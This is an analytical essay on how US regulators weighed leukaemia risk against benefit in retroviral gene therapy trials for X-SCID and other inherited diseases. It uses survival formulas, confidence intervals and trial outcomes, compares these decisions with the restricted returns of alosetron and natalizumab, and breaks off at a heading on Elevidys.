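An infant cannot volunteer to help future patients, and the rules for research on children largely prevent adults from making that choice for the infant. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* (2001) allows a hospital's review board to approve a trial with no prospect of direct benefit to the child only if the risk is no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. A treatment that had caused leukaemia in two of 11 children could not meet that condition. X-SCID trials therefore had to offer a possible benefit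 to the child, unless they went through a special procedure involving the FDA commissioner, an expert panel and public comment.

For trials of that sort, section 50.52 requires the board to find that the expected benefit justifies the risk. The board must also find that no available alternative offers a better balance of the two, as Baruch Brody had reminded the NIH committee. This requirement applied before the French leukaemias were known, and it means the board must consider how good an alternative a transplant would be.

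### A rule for choosing between gene therapy and a transplant

Neither committee published a formula for this comparison, but a simple one shows which facts matter. If survival is the only concern, a child should enter the gene therapy trial when

s(1 − rd) > a

where

- s is the chance of surviving with gene therapy, leaving leukaemia aside;
- r is the risk that gene therapy causes leukaemia;
- d is the chance that a child who develops this leukaemia dies of it;
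- a is the chance of surviving with the best alternative.

Severity enters the formula through a, because a patient with a deadly disease and no other treatment has little chance of surviving outside the trial. A good transplant raises a, even though the untreated disease is just as deadly. The formula also explains Terry Kwan's demand for some expected benefit. If nobody expects the treatment to help the patient, s is no higher than a, so any risk of fatal leukaemia makes the trial a bad choice for that patient, and only a benefit to others could justify it.

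The value of r was the least certain. Two of the nine children in whom the modified cells had taken hold developed leukaemia, a rate of 22 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 60 percent. If the true risk were 3 percent, two or more cases among nine children would be very unlikely, and if it were 60 percent, two or fewer would be equally unlikely.

The example uses 82 percent for s because the treatment restored immunity in nine of the 11 French children. This counts the other two as deaths, although they could still have had a transplant, and assumes that the nine would survive if they avoided leukaemia.

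It assumes that d is 25 percent. Gregory Reaman, a childhood cancer specialist, told the NIH committee that doctors cured 75 to 80 percent of children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the broader disease that included the French cases. The two French children were at a favourable age, but one had a very high white cell count and the other had a swelling in the chest, both of which Reaman associated with a worse outlook. A child with a weak immune system may also tolerate chemotherapy badly, so 25 percent could be too low.

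With these inputs, survival after gene therapy is 81 percent if r is 3 percent, 77 percent if r is 22 percent, and 70 percent if r is 60 percent.

### How well did transplants work?

The best American figures came from Duke University Medical Center, which gave marrow transplants to 89 infants with SCID between 1982 and 1998. *Hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation for the treatment of severe combined immunodeficiency* reported that all 12 infants who received marrow from a matched relative were alive, as were 60 of the 77 (78 percent) who received half-matched marrow from a parent. Follow-up ranged from three months to more than 16 years.

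European results were worse. Antoine, Müller and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term survival and transplantation of haemopoietic stem cells for immunodeficiencies*, analysed 475 patients with SCID from a registry of 37 hospitals. Three years after the transplant, 77 percent of those with a matched donor were alive with a working graft, compared with 54 percent of those with a mismatched donor. But the registry went back to 1968, and survival had improved over time. It also covered all forms of SCID. Boys with X-SCID have B cells, and patients with B cells did better after mismatched transplants than those without. The Duke figures are therefore probably closer to what a good hospital could offer in 2003.

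For a child whose first transplant had failed, the example uses a later figure that neither committee had. NEJM Journal Watch summarised a study of 240 children who had transplants between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 45 needed a second transplant, and 56 percent of those 45 survived. Some children had no such option. At the FDA committee's October 2002 meeting, a woman asked for the trials to continue because her grandson had already had four failed transplants. For a child like him, the value of a could be close to zero.

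Rearranging the formula gives the highest leukaemia risk at which gene therapy is still the better choice:

r < (s − a) ÷ (sd)

| Child | Assumed survival with the best alternative (a) | Gene therapy is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Has a matched sibling donor | 100% (12 of 12 at Duke) | Never |
| Has only a half-matched donor | 78% (60 of 77 at Duke) | r is below 19% |
| First transplant failed, second is possible | 56% (later second transplants) | Always |
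| No further transplant is possible | Close to 0 | Always, if gene therapy has any real chance of working |

The unknown risk of leukaemia changes which treatment is better only for a child with a half-matched donor. A child with a matched sibling should have the transplant even if gene therapy never causes leukaemia, because gene therapy fails to restore immunity in some children. For a child whose transplant has failed, gene therapy is the better choice even if the risk of leukaemia is 60 percent. The advisers recommended much the same, and changed their advice only for children with a half-matched donor. They excluded children with a matched donor even in October 2002, when they were willing to let the trials restart, and they still allowed children with failed transplants to take part after the second leukaemia.

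The change also fits the arithmetic. One of the nine children had developed leukaemia by October 2002, a rate of 11 percent, and two had by February 2003, a rate of 22 percent. The threshold of 19 percent lies between these rates, so the second case is enough to shift the choice from gene therapy to a half-matched transplant. The fit is partly luck, since other reasonable inputs would move the threshold.

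### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold for the half-matched child changes considerably with s and d. If a later transplant could save half of the children in whom gene therapy failed, the threshold would rise from 19 to 63 percent, just above the top of the interval for r. If half of the children with leukaemia died of it instead of a quarter, it would fall to 10 percent. With both changes, it would be 32 percent. Neither change affects the answer for the other children in the table.

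For the child whose transplant has failed, the weakest assumption is that gene therapy works as well as it did in the French infants, because such a child is probably older and may be sicker. The conclusion can hold even if this assumption is fairly far off. If r were 60 percent, gene therapy would still be better than a second transplant as long as s was above 66 percent.

The survival figures for transplants matter at least as much as r. With the other inputs unchanged, r affects the choice only if transplant survival is between about 70 and 81 percent. Below that range gene therapy is better for every value of r in the interval, and above it a transplant is. If the pooled European figure of 54 percent for mismatched transplants is used, gene therapy would be better for every child without a matched donor. If the pooled figure of 77 percent for matched transplants is right, the choice would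 depend on r even for children with a matched donor. This partly explains why British advisers declined to rank the half-matched transplant above gene therapy, while the American committees put it first.

The child's condition affects the choice too. In the study summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 94 percent of infants who had a transplant by the age of three and a half months survived. Among older infants, the rate was 90 percent for those who had never had an infection and 82 percent for those whose infections had cleared. All three rates are above the range in which r matters. But Alain Fischer said that all the French children except the two who developed leukaemia had had infections, some of them serious. A fair comparison with the French trial would use the transplant survival rate of equally ill infants, which was probably lower. The British proposal to decide child by child would have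 allowed doctors to make that comparison, whereas the American rule depended mainly on whether the child had a donor.

Transplants have since improved. A recent review, *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, reports that 92.5 percent of children whose SCID was found by newborn screening since 2010 survived for five years after a transplant. At that survival rate, the gene therapy of 2003 would be the worse choice even if it caused no leukaemia. Untreated X-SCID is as severe as it was then, but for most newborns there is no longer a case for accepting the old vector.

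The formula counts only deaths. Leukaemia treatment is long and unpleasant even for a child who recovers, with two to three years of maintenance chemotherapy after the initial phases, according to Reaman. A successful half-matched transplant can also leave a child dependent on treatment. At Duke, 45 of the 72 survivors were still receiving antibody infusions. Parents might reasonably weigh these burdens differently, and in the half-matched case the calculation is close enough for them to matter.

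### Why short follow-up could not settle the risk

More patients would narrow the interval for r, but only if doctors had followed them for long enough. By the spring of 2003, doctors in London had treated five children with X-SCID using a similar method, and none had symptoms of leukaemia, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*. Adding them to the nine French children would reduce the estimated risk from 22 to 14 percent, which is below the 19 percent threshold, so the half-matched child should apparently have gene therapy after all.

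Counting the London children as successes would be a mistake if most of them had been treated within the previous two years or so. If the leukaemia takes about three years to appear, a child will look healthy one year after treatment whether the risk is 3 percent or 60 percent. Including that child lowers the estimated risk without adding any information about it. Even if all five had been healthy well beyond the third year, their results alone would be compatible with a risk as high as 52 percent.

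Counting only the five or so French children who had passed the 34-month point by February 2003 raises the estimate to 40 percent, with an interval from 5 to 85 percent. On that estimate, the child with a half-matched donor should have the transplant. The choice can therefore depend on which healthy children are counted alongside the same two leukaemia cases.

Two of the French children had gone more than four years without leukaemia, according to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003) for June, and this was reassuring. But nobody knew whether four years was long enough, and by March 2005 a third French child had developed the disease, as California Healthline reported.

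Animal experiments could not provide a better estimate. Peter Aplan of the National Cancer Institute told the NIH committee about mice in which LMO2 or its close relative LMO1 was abnormally active. Between 9 and 72 percent of them developed T-cell leukaemia, depending on the experiment, usually late in life. That range is as wide as the one from the French trial. The gene was also already active in these mice, so the experiments cannot show how often a vector would activate it in a child.

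Daniel Salomon's request for two more years of follow-up therefore mattered most for children with only a half-matched donor, because the extra data could show whether r was above the point at which gene therapy became the worse choice for them. The data were unlikely to change the decision for children who had a matched sibling or no transplant left to try.

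## What happened to patients after the trials reopened?

An American trial that used retroviruses in blood stem cells needed a rewritten consent form to get off clinical hold, along with a plan to check patients' blood for any one family of cells that was becoming dominant. Carolyn Wilson of the FDA explained the monitoring requirement to the agency's committee in February 2003, according to *Calculating Risk/Benefit in X-Linked Severe Combined Immune Deficiency Disorder (X-SCID) Gene Therapy* (2006), a study of the committee's transcripts. Inactive trials would have to meet the same conditions before resuming. The FDA also recommended monitoring plans for retroviral trials that used other types of cell, though it had never put those trials on hold.

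### Consent forms, blood tests and 15 years of follow-up

In October 2002, the committee had asked for consent forms that were "potent and direct". According to Wilson and Simek, it wanted the forms to leave out mitigating factors, such as how many patients had been treated and that a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. Leaving these out probably made the warning harder to dismiss. But parents who read that gene therapy had caused leukaemia, without learning in how many children, could not compare gene therapy with a transplant. *Calculating Risk/Benefit* argues that parents needed this comparison and should have been told how often transplants worked, what treatment for leukaemia involved, and that T cells took about 12 months to reach a protective level after a transplant but only three after gene therapy.

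David Harlan, a committee member, saw a weakness in relying on consent, because parents tend to assume that doctors would not offer their child a treatment they thought really dangerous. He therefore asked whether consent or regulation should decide who could take part. The committee chose regulation for X-SCID, limiting those trials to children with no other option, but according to the Washington Post it relied mostly on consent and monitoring for the 27 trials in other diseases.

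The committee left the details of the blood tests to each trial. Investigators would set their own thresholds for further analysis, and a sponsor could argue that its patients did not need the tests. If one family of cells began to take over, a laboratory could find out where the vector had inserted itself into the cells' DNA, which might allow doctors to start treatment earlier. The committee rejected routine storage of samples, although stored samples would have let researchers find out later when a dangerous family of cells first appeared.

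In November 2000, before the leukaemias, the FDA's advisers wanted less follow-up. They called the agency's policy for retroviral trials unrealistic and said that the government or a non-profit organisation should take over follow-up from sponsors after five years, according to BioCentury's *Tracking gene therapies* (2000). The FDA's 2006 guidance instead recommended observing patients for 15 years if they had received a vector that inserts itself into DNA, and the agency kept that period when it revised the guidance in 2020. In Europe, the registry for Strimvelis, a gene therapy for ADA-SCID, also follows patients for at least 15 years, according to *Gene therapy in rare diseases*.

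### A third leukaemia and a dead monkey

By early 2005, one of the first two French children with leukaemia had relapsed after a bone marrow transplant and died. A third child, aged three, had developed the disease 32 months after gene therapy, a delay similar to that in the first two cases. In the third child's cells, the vector appeared to have inserted itself near LMO2 and three other cancer genes, according to NIH's June 2005 minutes.

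One of 42 monkeys given similar gene therapy died of cancer six years after treatment, twice the delay seen in the French children. The cancer was a myeloid sarcoma, which comes from a different branch of the blood system. It had spread to the liver, kidneys and skin, but the monkey had no leukaemic cells in its blood, so an ordinary blood count might have missed it, though a test for a dominant family of cells might have caught it. A study in mice suggested that the X-SCID gene could itself act with LMO2 to cause tumours.

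The FDA suspended the three American SCID trials again, without a formal announcement. Their sponsors had to revise the consent forms and repeat most of the approval process, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*.

On 4 March 2005, the FDA committee, by then renamed the Cellular, Tissue and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee, set different terms for different trials, much as it had in 2003. The X-SCID trials at NIH and the University of Southern California could treat only patients who had not responded to reasonable alternatives. The university's ADA-SCID trial could continue. Members acknowledged that very few children would qualify for X-SCID gene therapy on these terms, according to *Limiting Gene Therapy for Kids* (2005).

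The committee decided against extending the X-SCID risk to other conditions because the biology of X-SCID was unusual and leukaemia had appeared in only one study, according to Pink Sheet's *X-SCID Gene Therapy Risks Not Generalizable To Other Conditions, Cmte. Says*. The second reason was weak, because few other trials had worked well enough to reveal the same danger.

The NIH committee reviewed the evidence on 15 March and adopted its statement in June by 18 votes to 0. It kept the 2003 limits on X-SCID studies but now wanted every such study reviewed case by case. In 2003 it had mentioned these reviews only as a way to get an exception. It still found too little evidence of harm to stop other retroviral trials. It revisited the X-SCID results in 2007 and 2008, according to NIH's *Current Perspectives on Gene Transfer for X-linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease (X-SCID)*.

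Mahendra Rao, the FDA committee's chair, said the new data did not suggest a heightened risk. *Calculating Risk/Benefit* disputes this, citing the third leukaemia and the animal results. Both positions are defensible. Three of the nine children in whom the modified cells had taken hold now had leukaemia, which raised the estimated risk from 22 percent to 33 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval moved from 3–60 percent to 7–70 percent. The new estimate was worse, but well within the range the committee had already had to consider in 2003.

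These results covered the two more years of data that Daniel Salomon had asked for in February 2003. They strengthened the case for trying a transplant first in a child with only a half-matched donor. They did not settle it, because the interval still included 19 percent, the threshold at which gene therapy and a transplant would offer equal survival.

### The final count in X-SCID

By October 2003, the London trial and most of the other suspended X-SCID trials had resumed, but only for patients with no other treatment option, according to a Progress Educational Trust news item, *study shows how gene therapy caused leukaemia*. Doctors in Paris and London treated 20 patients with the original type of vector. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* reports that six of them developed T-cell leukaemia, five in Paris and one in London. One of the six died. The other five responded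 well to chemotherapy, and their T cells largely recovered without an immediate need for a transplant. Another patient died of a cause other than leukaemia, leaving 18 of the 20 alive.

The London leukaemia came to light in 2007, in a boy who had received gene therapy about two years earlier. When he was treated, the trial had already reopened and regulators had reviewed the third French case, so the authorities had knowingly accepted the risk of leukaemia for patients like him.

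The six cases appeared between 2 and 14 years after treatment. Earlier reviews, such as *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies*, count only five, all within five years of treatment. If investigators had stopped monitoring patients after five years, as the FDA's advisers would have allowed in 2000, they could have missed the sixth case. The FDA's 15-year monitoring period would have included it.

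The London trial also provides a rough test of a prediction John Coffin made to the FDA committee in February 2003. He said that after one leukaemia, the true rate might have been one in a thousand or one in a million, but after two among nine children "the real denominator is nine". He expected doctors who repeated the French protocol in similar patients to see the same thing again. London's trial was close to a repeat, and one of its 10 patients developed leukaemia, compared with five of 10 in Paris. (*Gene therapy for PIDs* counts nine patients in Paris, and the FDA counted 11.) If the two trials carried the same risk, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The results are therefore consistent with Coffin's prediction, but also with a much lower risk in London.

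Across the two trials, 30 percent of patients developed leukaemia, with an interval of 12 to 54 percent. The advisers were right to regard X-SCID gene therapy as dangerous, but it is less clear that they were right to put the half-matched transplant first. Survival was 90 percent after gene therapy, compared with 78 percent after half-matched transplants at Duke. However, with only 20 patients, the true figure for gene therapy could be as low as 68 percent, and transplants had improved since the Duke series began in 1982. The leukaemia turned out to be usually treatable, but the advisers could not have relied on that in February 2003.

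X-SCID trials later resumed widely because researchers built vectors without the strong genetic switches that had activated LMO2. Newer vectors have not eliminated the danger, since patients have developed blood cancers after receiving Skysona, a gene therapy for a brain disease.

### One leukaemia in ADA-SCID

The advisers set looser terms for ADA-SCID in 2003, and they had good evidence of benefit. Claudio Bordignon, who led the work in Milan, told the FDA committee that immune recovery was clearly better after gene therapy than after a mismatched transplant. He had seen no dangerous growth of cells in his patients, and no adverse event in more than 300 animals given blood stem cells modified with a similar vector. Adrian Thrasher of the London team said that only 30 percent of ADA-SCID patients across Europe survived mismatched transplants.

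By 2013, doctors had given gene therapy to more than 40 patients with ADA-SCID at various centres, according to *Gene therapy on the move*. European regulators approved the Milan treatment, Strimvelis, in 2016 for patients without a matched related donor. All 18 children who received it during development were alive at least three years later, as Monaco, Gabaldo and colleagues (2018) reported in a conference abstract.

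In October 2020, Orchard Therapeutics announced that a patient who had received Strimvelis had T-cell leukaemia, according to *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles*. The patient had joined a special access programme before the product's approval, so the disease took roughly four years or more to appear. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* later traced the leukaemia to the same mechanism as in Paris, an insertion at LMO2 followed by other mutations common in this cancer.

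One case in more than 40 patients is a rate of at most 2.5 percent, with an interval from almost zero to 13 percent. If gene therapy carried the same risk for both diseases, a difference as large as one case in 40 ADA-SCID patients versus six in 20 X-SCID patients would arise by chance about once in 240 times. Shorter follow-up of the later ADA-SCID patients could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the investigators had followed their earliest patients for more than 20 years. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of gene therapy* reported 100 percent five-year survival among the ADA-SCID patients it covered.

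The looser terms were therefore justified, though possibly not for the reason that seemed most plausible in 2003. Scientists then suspected that the growth receptor encoded by the X-SCID gene had contributed to the leukemias. Later work did not find the abnormal activity this theory predicted, according to *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches*. The vector also landed near LMO2 and other cancer genes in ADA-SCID patients, in a pattern similar to X-SCID's. Something about ADA-SCID or its treatment seems to have protected these patients, but researchers have not established what.

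### The German trials

Two German trials are the hardest test of the American advisers' view that the risk was lower for diseases other than X-SCID. Both trials treated such diseases by using retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. The FDA had neither halted nor reopened them, so their results cannot show how patients in the 27 American trials fared.

The first trial was for chronic granulomatous disease, in which white blood cells cannot kill certain bacteria and fungi. German experts had kept it on hold in February 2003, and doctors in Frankfurt treated two men in 2004. Both improved at first but then developed myelodysplasia, a failure of the bone marrow that often turns into leukaemia, and one died of an infection 27 months after treatment. Across the early trials of this type of vector for the disease, three of five patients developed myelodysplasia.

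The vector had switched on a gene called EVI1 in these patients. The gene missing in this disease encodes part of an enzyme rather than a growth receptor, so the patients should have been fairly safe if the danger in X-SCID had come mainly from the receptor. The Frankfurt vector carried switches from a different mouse virus that are especially active in myeloid cells, the branch of the blood system affected by the disease, which may have made it more dangerous there.

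Christopher Baum of Hannover Medical School had already told the FDA committee about a myeloid leukaemia in mice in October 2002. His team had put retrovirally modified stem cells into mice, then transplanted their bone marrow into other mice. According to a February 2006 FDA transcript, six of the 10 mice that received this marrow developed a disease like acute myeloid leukaemia, linked to insertions in EVI1. By then the FDA wanted to develop the experiment into a standard test for new vectors. An adviser who knew of these mice had reason to doubt that the danger was confined to LMO2, T cells or X-SCID.

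The second trial was for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes bleeding, eczema and repeated infections. Doctors in Hanover treated 10 children from 2006 onwards. Most recovered much of their immune function, but seven developed leukaemia within about five years. *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles* attributes leukaemia in these patients to insertions near LMO2. Three patients with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome died after receiving the older vectors, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of gene therapy*.

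| Disease | Patients treated with older vectors | Leukaemia or myelodysplasia | Deaths | Timing and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-SCID (Paris and London) | 20 | 6 | 2, one from leukaemia | Cases appeared after 2 to 14 years |
| ADA-SCID (several centres) | More than 40 | 1 | None within five years in the meta-analysis | More than 20 years for the earliest Milan patients |
| Chronic granulomatous disease (early trials, including Frankfurt) | 5 | 3 | 2 in the meta-analysis, which may include other trials | First Frankfurt death after 27 months |
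| Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome (Hanover) | 10 | 7 | 3 | Leukaemias appeared within about five years |

The advisers were right about ADA-SCID, but a rule that treated every disease except X-SCID as lower risk would have been wrong. Patients treated for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome and chronic granulomatous disease had higher rates of blood cancer and related disorders than those treated for X-SCID, although the numbers are too small to rank the three with confidence. The American committee wanted trials in other diseases to be monitored and, by some accounts, reviewed individually, but a trial in either of these two diseases would still have started with a presumption in its favour. The results of the American trials then under way could not have shown that presumption to be wrong, because few had put the new gene into enough long-lived cells to reveal the risk.

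### What became of the American trials

The American X-SCID trials had not yet treated anyone when the first leukaemia appeared, according to an NIH overview from December 2002. A team at NIH led by Harry Malech and Jennifer Puck later treated three patients aged 10 to 14 whose earlier transplants had not given them adequate immunity. Only the youngest clearly improved. Two older patients treated in Europe also did worse than the infants.

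This shows a problem with allowing a treatment only as a last resort. The rule reserved gene therapy for children whose transplants had failed, who were usually older, and in whom the treatment worked less well. The FDA committee had noted this danger in October 2002. According to Wilson and Simek, it thought that Alain Fischer's success might have depended on treating children who had not had a transplant, and that gene therapy should not be considered a "salvage" therapy. Four months later it restricted X-SCID gene therapy to roughly that role. For a child with no other option, even a modest chance of benefit could justify the risk, but researchers could infer little from poor results in such patients about how well the treatment would have worked in infants.

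The American ADA-SCID trial had better prospects. Donald Kohn, who worked on it, listed ADA-SCID among the diseases in which recent trials had restored immunity (*Update on Gene Therapy for Immunodeficiencies*, 2010). The early patients had stayed on the enzyme drug, which removed the corrected cells' advantage over uncorrected ones. Later teams modified more of the stem cells and gave patients mild chemotherapy to make room for the modified cells. Americans were among the patients treated worldwide, and the one known case of leukaemia was in Milan.

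Much less information is available about the 27 trials in other diseases. Thirteen had satisfied the FDA on consent and monitoring by June 2003, but no published list follows each trial from the hold to its final results. Blood stem cell research did continue. In February 2006, Carolyn Wilson said that about a third of current retroviral trials used these cells. The proportion had been half (30 of 60) in January 2003. The fall might mean that some stem cell trials had closed, or that more trials in other cells had begun. In June 2005, the NIH committee was reviewing a new proposal to modify the blood stem cells of patients with brain tumours so that the cells could withstand chemotherapy.

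All the leukaemias counted here arose in European trials. The absence of cases in American trials is weak evidence that the FDA was right to let them restart, unless those trials successfully treated many patients and followed them for a long time.

### What a small trial without leukaemia can show

Suppose that a treatment gives each patient a risk r of leukaemia. The chance that none of n patients develops it is

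(1 − r)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n patients has the disease, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

Doctors had seen no leukaemia in the 18 children in the Strimvelis development programme, but that result was compatible with a risk of up to 3/18, or about 17 percent. It made a risk as high as the 30 percent in X-SCID unlikely, but could not show that the treatment was safe. For the more than 40 ADA-SCID patients treated by 2013, the upper limit was about 7 percent. The leukaemia announced in 2020 therefore did not contradict the earlier results.

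Most of the 27 other American trials were probably smaller. They had several hundred patients in total when the FDA halted them, which suggests an average of perhaps 10 to 20 each. If no one in a trial of that size developed leukaemia, the risk could still be as high as 30 percent with 10 patients, or 15 percent with 20. The approximation is too crude for the three older X-SCID patients at NIH, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63 percent. A trial would need about 100 patients, with no cases of leukaemia, to lower the limit to 3 percent.

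Even 100 patients are too few to establish the risk if the treatment hardly works. In January 2003, Kohn counted more than 100 American patients, none with such a cancer, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the risk. But few of them had enough lasting modified cells to face the danger that appeared in Paris. The rule also assumes that investigators have watched every patient for long enough.

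Anastasios Tsiatis, a statistician on the FDA committee, proposed in October 2002 that the advisers count years of observation instead of patients. They estimated one leukaemia in about 15 patient-years for the French trial. Counting years is better than counting patients when some patients joined recently, but it treats every year after the infusion as equally risky, although this leukaemia takes two years or more to appear.

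Small trials are much better at revealing a large danger than at ruling out a moderate one. Seven of the 10 children in Hanover developed leukaemia, which makes a true risk below 35 percent very unlikely. Even if all 10 had stayed healthy, the trial could not have provided equally strong evidence of safety. The FDA could reasonably stop a class of trials after two cases, but it had no comparable way to clear the other trials quickly.

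Deaths are an even weaker guide to safety. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of gene therapy* found 21 deaths over 1,556 patient-years of blood stem cell gene therapy for inherited diseases. The death rate was 0.59 per 100 patient-years with the older retroviral vectors and 1.01 with lentiviral vectors, which derive from HIV and which most researchers regard as safer. The difference could be due to chance, and the patients had different diseases. Many patients with leukaemia survived, while other patients died of the disease the gene therapy was meant to treat.

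### Patients who waited

At the February 2003 meeting, Joanne Kurtzberg, a transplant doctor on the FDA committee, argued that postponing the trials could cause harm, because babies with SCID cannot wait until they are older to be treated. Nobody appears to have counted how many patients became sicker or died because a trial was on hold, so the number can only be estimated.

Newborn screening later found SCID in about one American baby in 58,000, or roughly 70 of the 4 million or so born each year. X-SCID accounts for 40 to 50 percent of cases, according to *Gene therapy for PIDs*, so about 30 American boys a year had the disease. If 22 percent of them died after a half-matched transplant, as at Duke, no more than six or seven a year would have needed another treatment, and some would have died too soon to receive it. From February 2003, the advisers were willing to let such children into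 the trials. The full hold on SCID trials before then lasted about five months and might have affected two or three children.

The restriction also kept out infants who had a half-matched donor and had not yet tried a transplant. Suppose that a small American trial would have treated five of them a year, and that survival was 90 percent with gene therapy and 78 percent with a transplant. Sending all five for transplants would have led to about one extra death every 20 months. But the true difference in survival might be smaller, or might even favour transplants, and each year one or two of the five would have avoided leukaemia and its treatment by having a transplant instead of gene therapy.

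In the other diseases, delay probably did most patients little harm, because the treatments rarely worked. The patients with the least time were those with advanced cancer in trials that modified mature T cells. The FDA had not halted these trials, but NIH's letter of 14 January delayed some of them until NIH published narrower advice on 20 March. Half of the melanoma patients eligible for Steven Rosenberg's research were likely to die within a year. At a steady death rate, about 12 in 100 would have died in those nine weeks. An early trial would have saved few of these patients, but they could not have joined one later.

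## How have other medicines fared when they came back for some patients only?

The FDA let a withdrawn drug back on sale for a small fraction of its former patients eight months before its advisers sorted the gene therapy trials into groups. It has since made similar decisions about a multiple sclerosis drug and a gene therapy for a muscle disease. In 2025 it narrowed the use of a second gene therapy without first taking it off the market. The agency sometimes favoured the patients with the greatest need and sometimes those at the lowest risk.

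### Alosetron returned because patients demanded it

The FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The FDA says that by November it had reports of at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine, and 21 cases of serious complications from constipation. Relias Media's *Alosetron tablets removed from market* lists 34 hospital stays without surgery, 10 operations and three deaths among these cases. Public Citizen, a consumer group that petitioned for a ban in August 2000, noted that four patients in clinical trials had already developed ischaemic colitis before the drug was approved.

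In November 2000 the FDA offered Glaxo Wellcome, the manufacturer of alosetron, a restricted distribution programme under which severely affected patients could continue treatment with close monitoring. The company chose to withdraw the drug completely, so these patients lost access to it for about a year and a half.

Alosetron's safety record looked no better when the drug came back. By April 2002, according to Public Citizen, the FDA had received 84 reports of ischaemic colitis and 113 of severe constipation. The drug had been off the market for most of that time, so most of the new reports probably concerned women who had taken it earlier. The change was in the pressure from patients, who said that nothing else relieved their symptoms. *FDA approves restricted marketing of alosetron*, in Drug Topics, says they lobbied both the agency and the company relentlessly, and calls the return of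 a withdrawn drug unprecedented. The terms were close to what the FDA had offered in 2000, so public demand probably did more to bring the company back than to change the agency's view of the risk.

On 7 June 2002, the FDA (2002) approved the drug only for women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant irritable bowel syndrome whom conventional treatment had failed. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme. Fewer than 5 percent of cases of the syndrome are severe, according to *Bowel drug to go back on market*. About a third of all patients have the diarrhoea-predominant form. If the same is true of severe cases, fewer than 2 in 100 people with the syndrome could qualify, even before excluding men and anyone who had not tried other treatments.

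These conditions selected the women who most needed the drug. Neither severe symptoms nor the failure of an earlier drug shows that a woman is less likely to develop colitis. The rule could reduce the total harm by reducing the number of users, and it limited the risk to the women who stood to gain most. *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a 2017 review, reports that about 1 in 800 treated patients develops ischaemic colitis and that 1 in 4 has an overall improvement she would not otherwise have had. Among 800 women, about 200 would improve because of the drug and one would develop colitis. A woman with mild symptoms has less to gain from improvement, though colitis is just as dangerous for her.

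Use of alosetron remained very limited after its return. In 2010 the FDA approved a new version of the programme, which required doctors to train and enrol and included a signed form. The agency ended these requirements in 2023 because studies of patients taking the drug had shown it to be safer than first thought, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. This second loosening came 21 years after the first and removed only the special programme. American specialist societies still recommend alosetron only for women with severe disease after conventional treatment has failed. The review calls for research on whether a broader group could take it safely, which the existing safety record does not show because it comes mostly from a small, selected group treated by trained doctors.

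### Natalizumab and the search for patients at low risk

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug is an antibody that stops immune cells from passing from the bloodstream into the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results. On 28 February 2005, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended all use after two trial participants developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), according to NEJM Clinician. PML is a brain infection caused by the JC virus. One of the two participants died and the other was severely disabled. Investigators later confirmed a third case, also fatal.

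Natalizumab returned in two steps. The first came in February 2006, when the FDA lifted its hold on the clinical trials, but only for patients with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis who had already received the drug in a trial. These patients may have been the easiest to monitor, since investigators already had their records, but they were not obviously the sickest or those at least risk.

In March the agency's advisers on neurological drugs recommended compulsory registration and regular follow-up, according to Patient Care Online. Sales resumed in June. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* gives two conditions. Patients were to take the drug on its own, because nobody knew enough about how other drugs that act on the immune system would affect the risk. The drug was also meant for patients who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not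 tolerate them.

The first condition, which concerned risk, was stricter on the label than the second, which concerned need. Slides by Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, show that natalizumab was approved only for use without other drugs. On the label, it was only "generally recommended" for patients who met the condition about earlier treatment. A doctor could therefore give it as a first treatment without contradicting the label, but combining it with another immune drug would go beyond the approved use.

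The registration programme, called TOUCH, was much stricter than a warning on a label. According to Drug Topics, doctors had to confirm that the patient had a relapsing form of the disease and get a brain scan before the first infusion, so they could later tell PML from a relapse. They had to examine the patient after three months, after six, and then every six months, including once after treatment ended. Patients had to tell the programme if they planned to change doctors or infusion sites. The manufacturer reviewed how well the programme was working, quarterly at first, and reported the results to the FDA.

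The FDA later reported in an alert that there had been no new cases in the United States, where about 7,500 patients had taken the drug for more than a year, 3,300 of them for at least 18 months. By the rule of three, no cases among 3,300 patients is still consistent with a risk of about 1 in 1,100. At that rate, 100,000 patients treated for as long would have about 90 infections. Registration could help doctors find an infection early but could not prevent one. More cases appeared as more people took the drug for longer.

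A blood test later let doctors separate patients by risk. It detects antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been infected. Suppose the average risk of PML is 1 in 1,000, half of all patients carry the virus, and only carriers can develop PML. The risk is then 2 in 1,000 for carriers and zero for everyone else. In practice, the risk for patients who test negative is not quite zero, because the test can miss an infection and a patient can catch the virus later.

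Testing for the virus can reverse the order of priority. The 2006 recommendation would put a patient for whom two other drugs had failed ahead of a newly diagnosed patient. If only the first patient carries the virus, the second faces much less danger. Choosing patients by need would make the lower-risk patient wait and would not reveal the other's higher risk.

### Elevidys resumed first for boys who could walk

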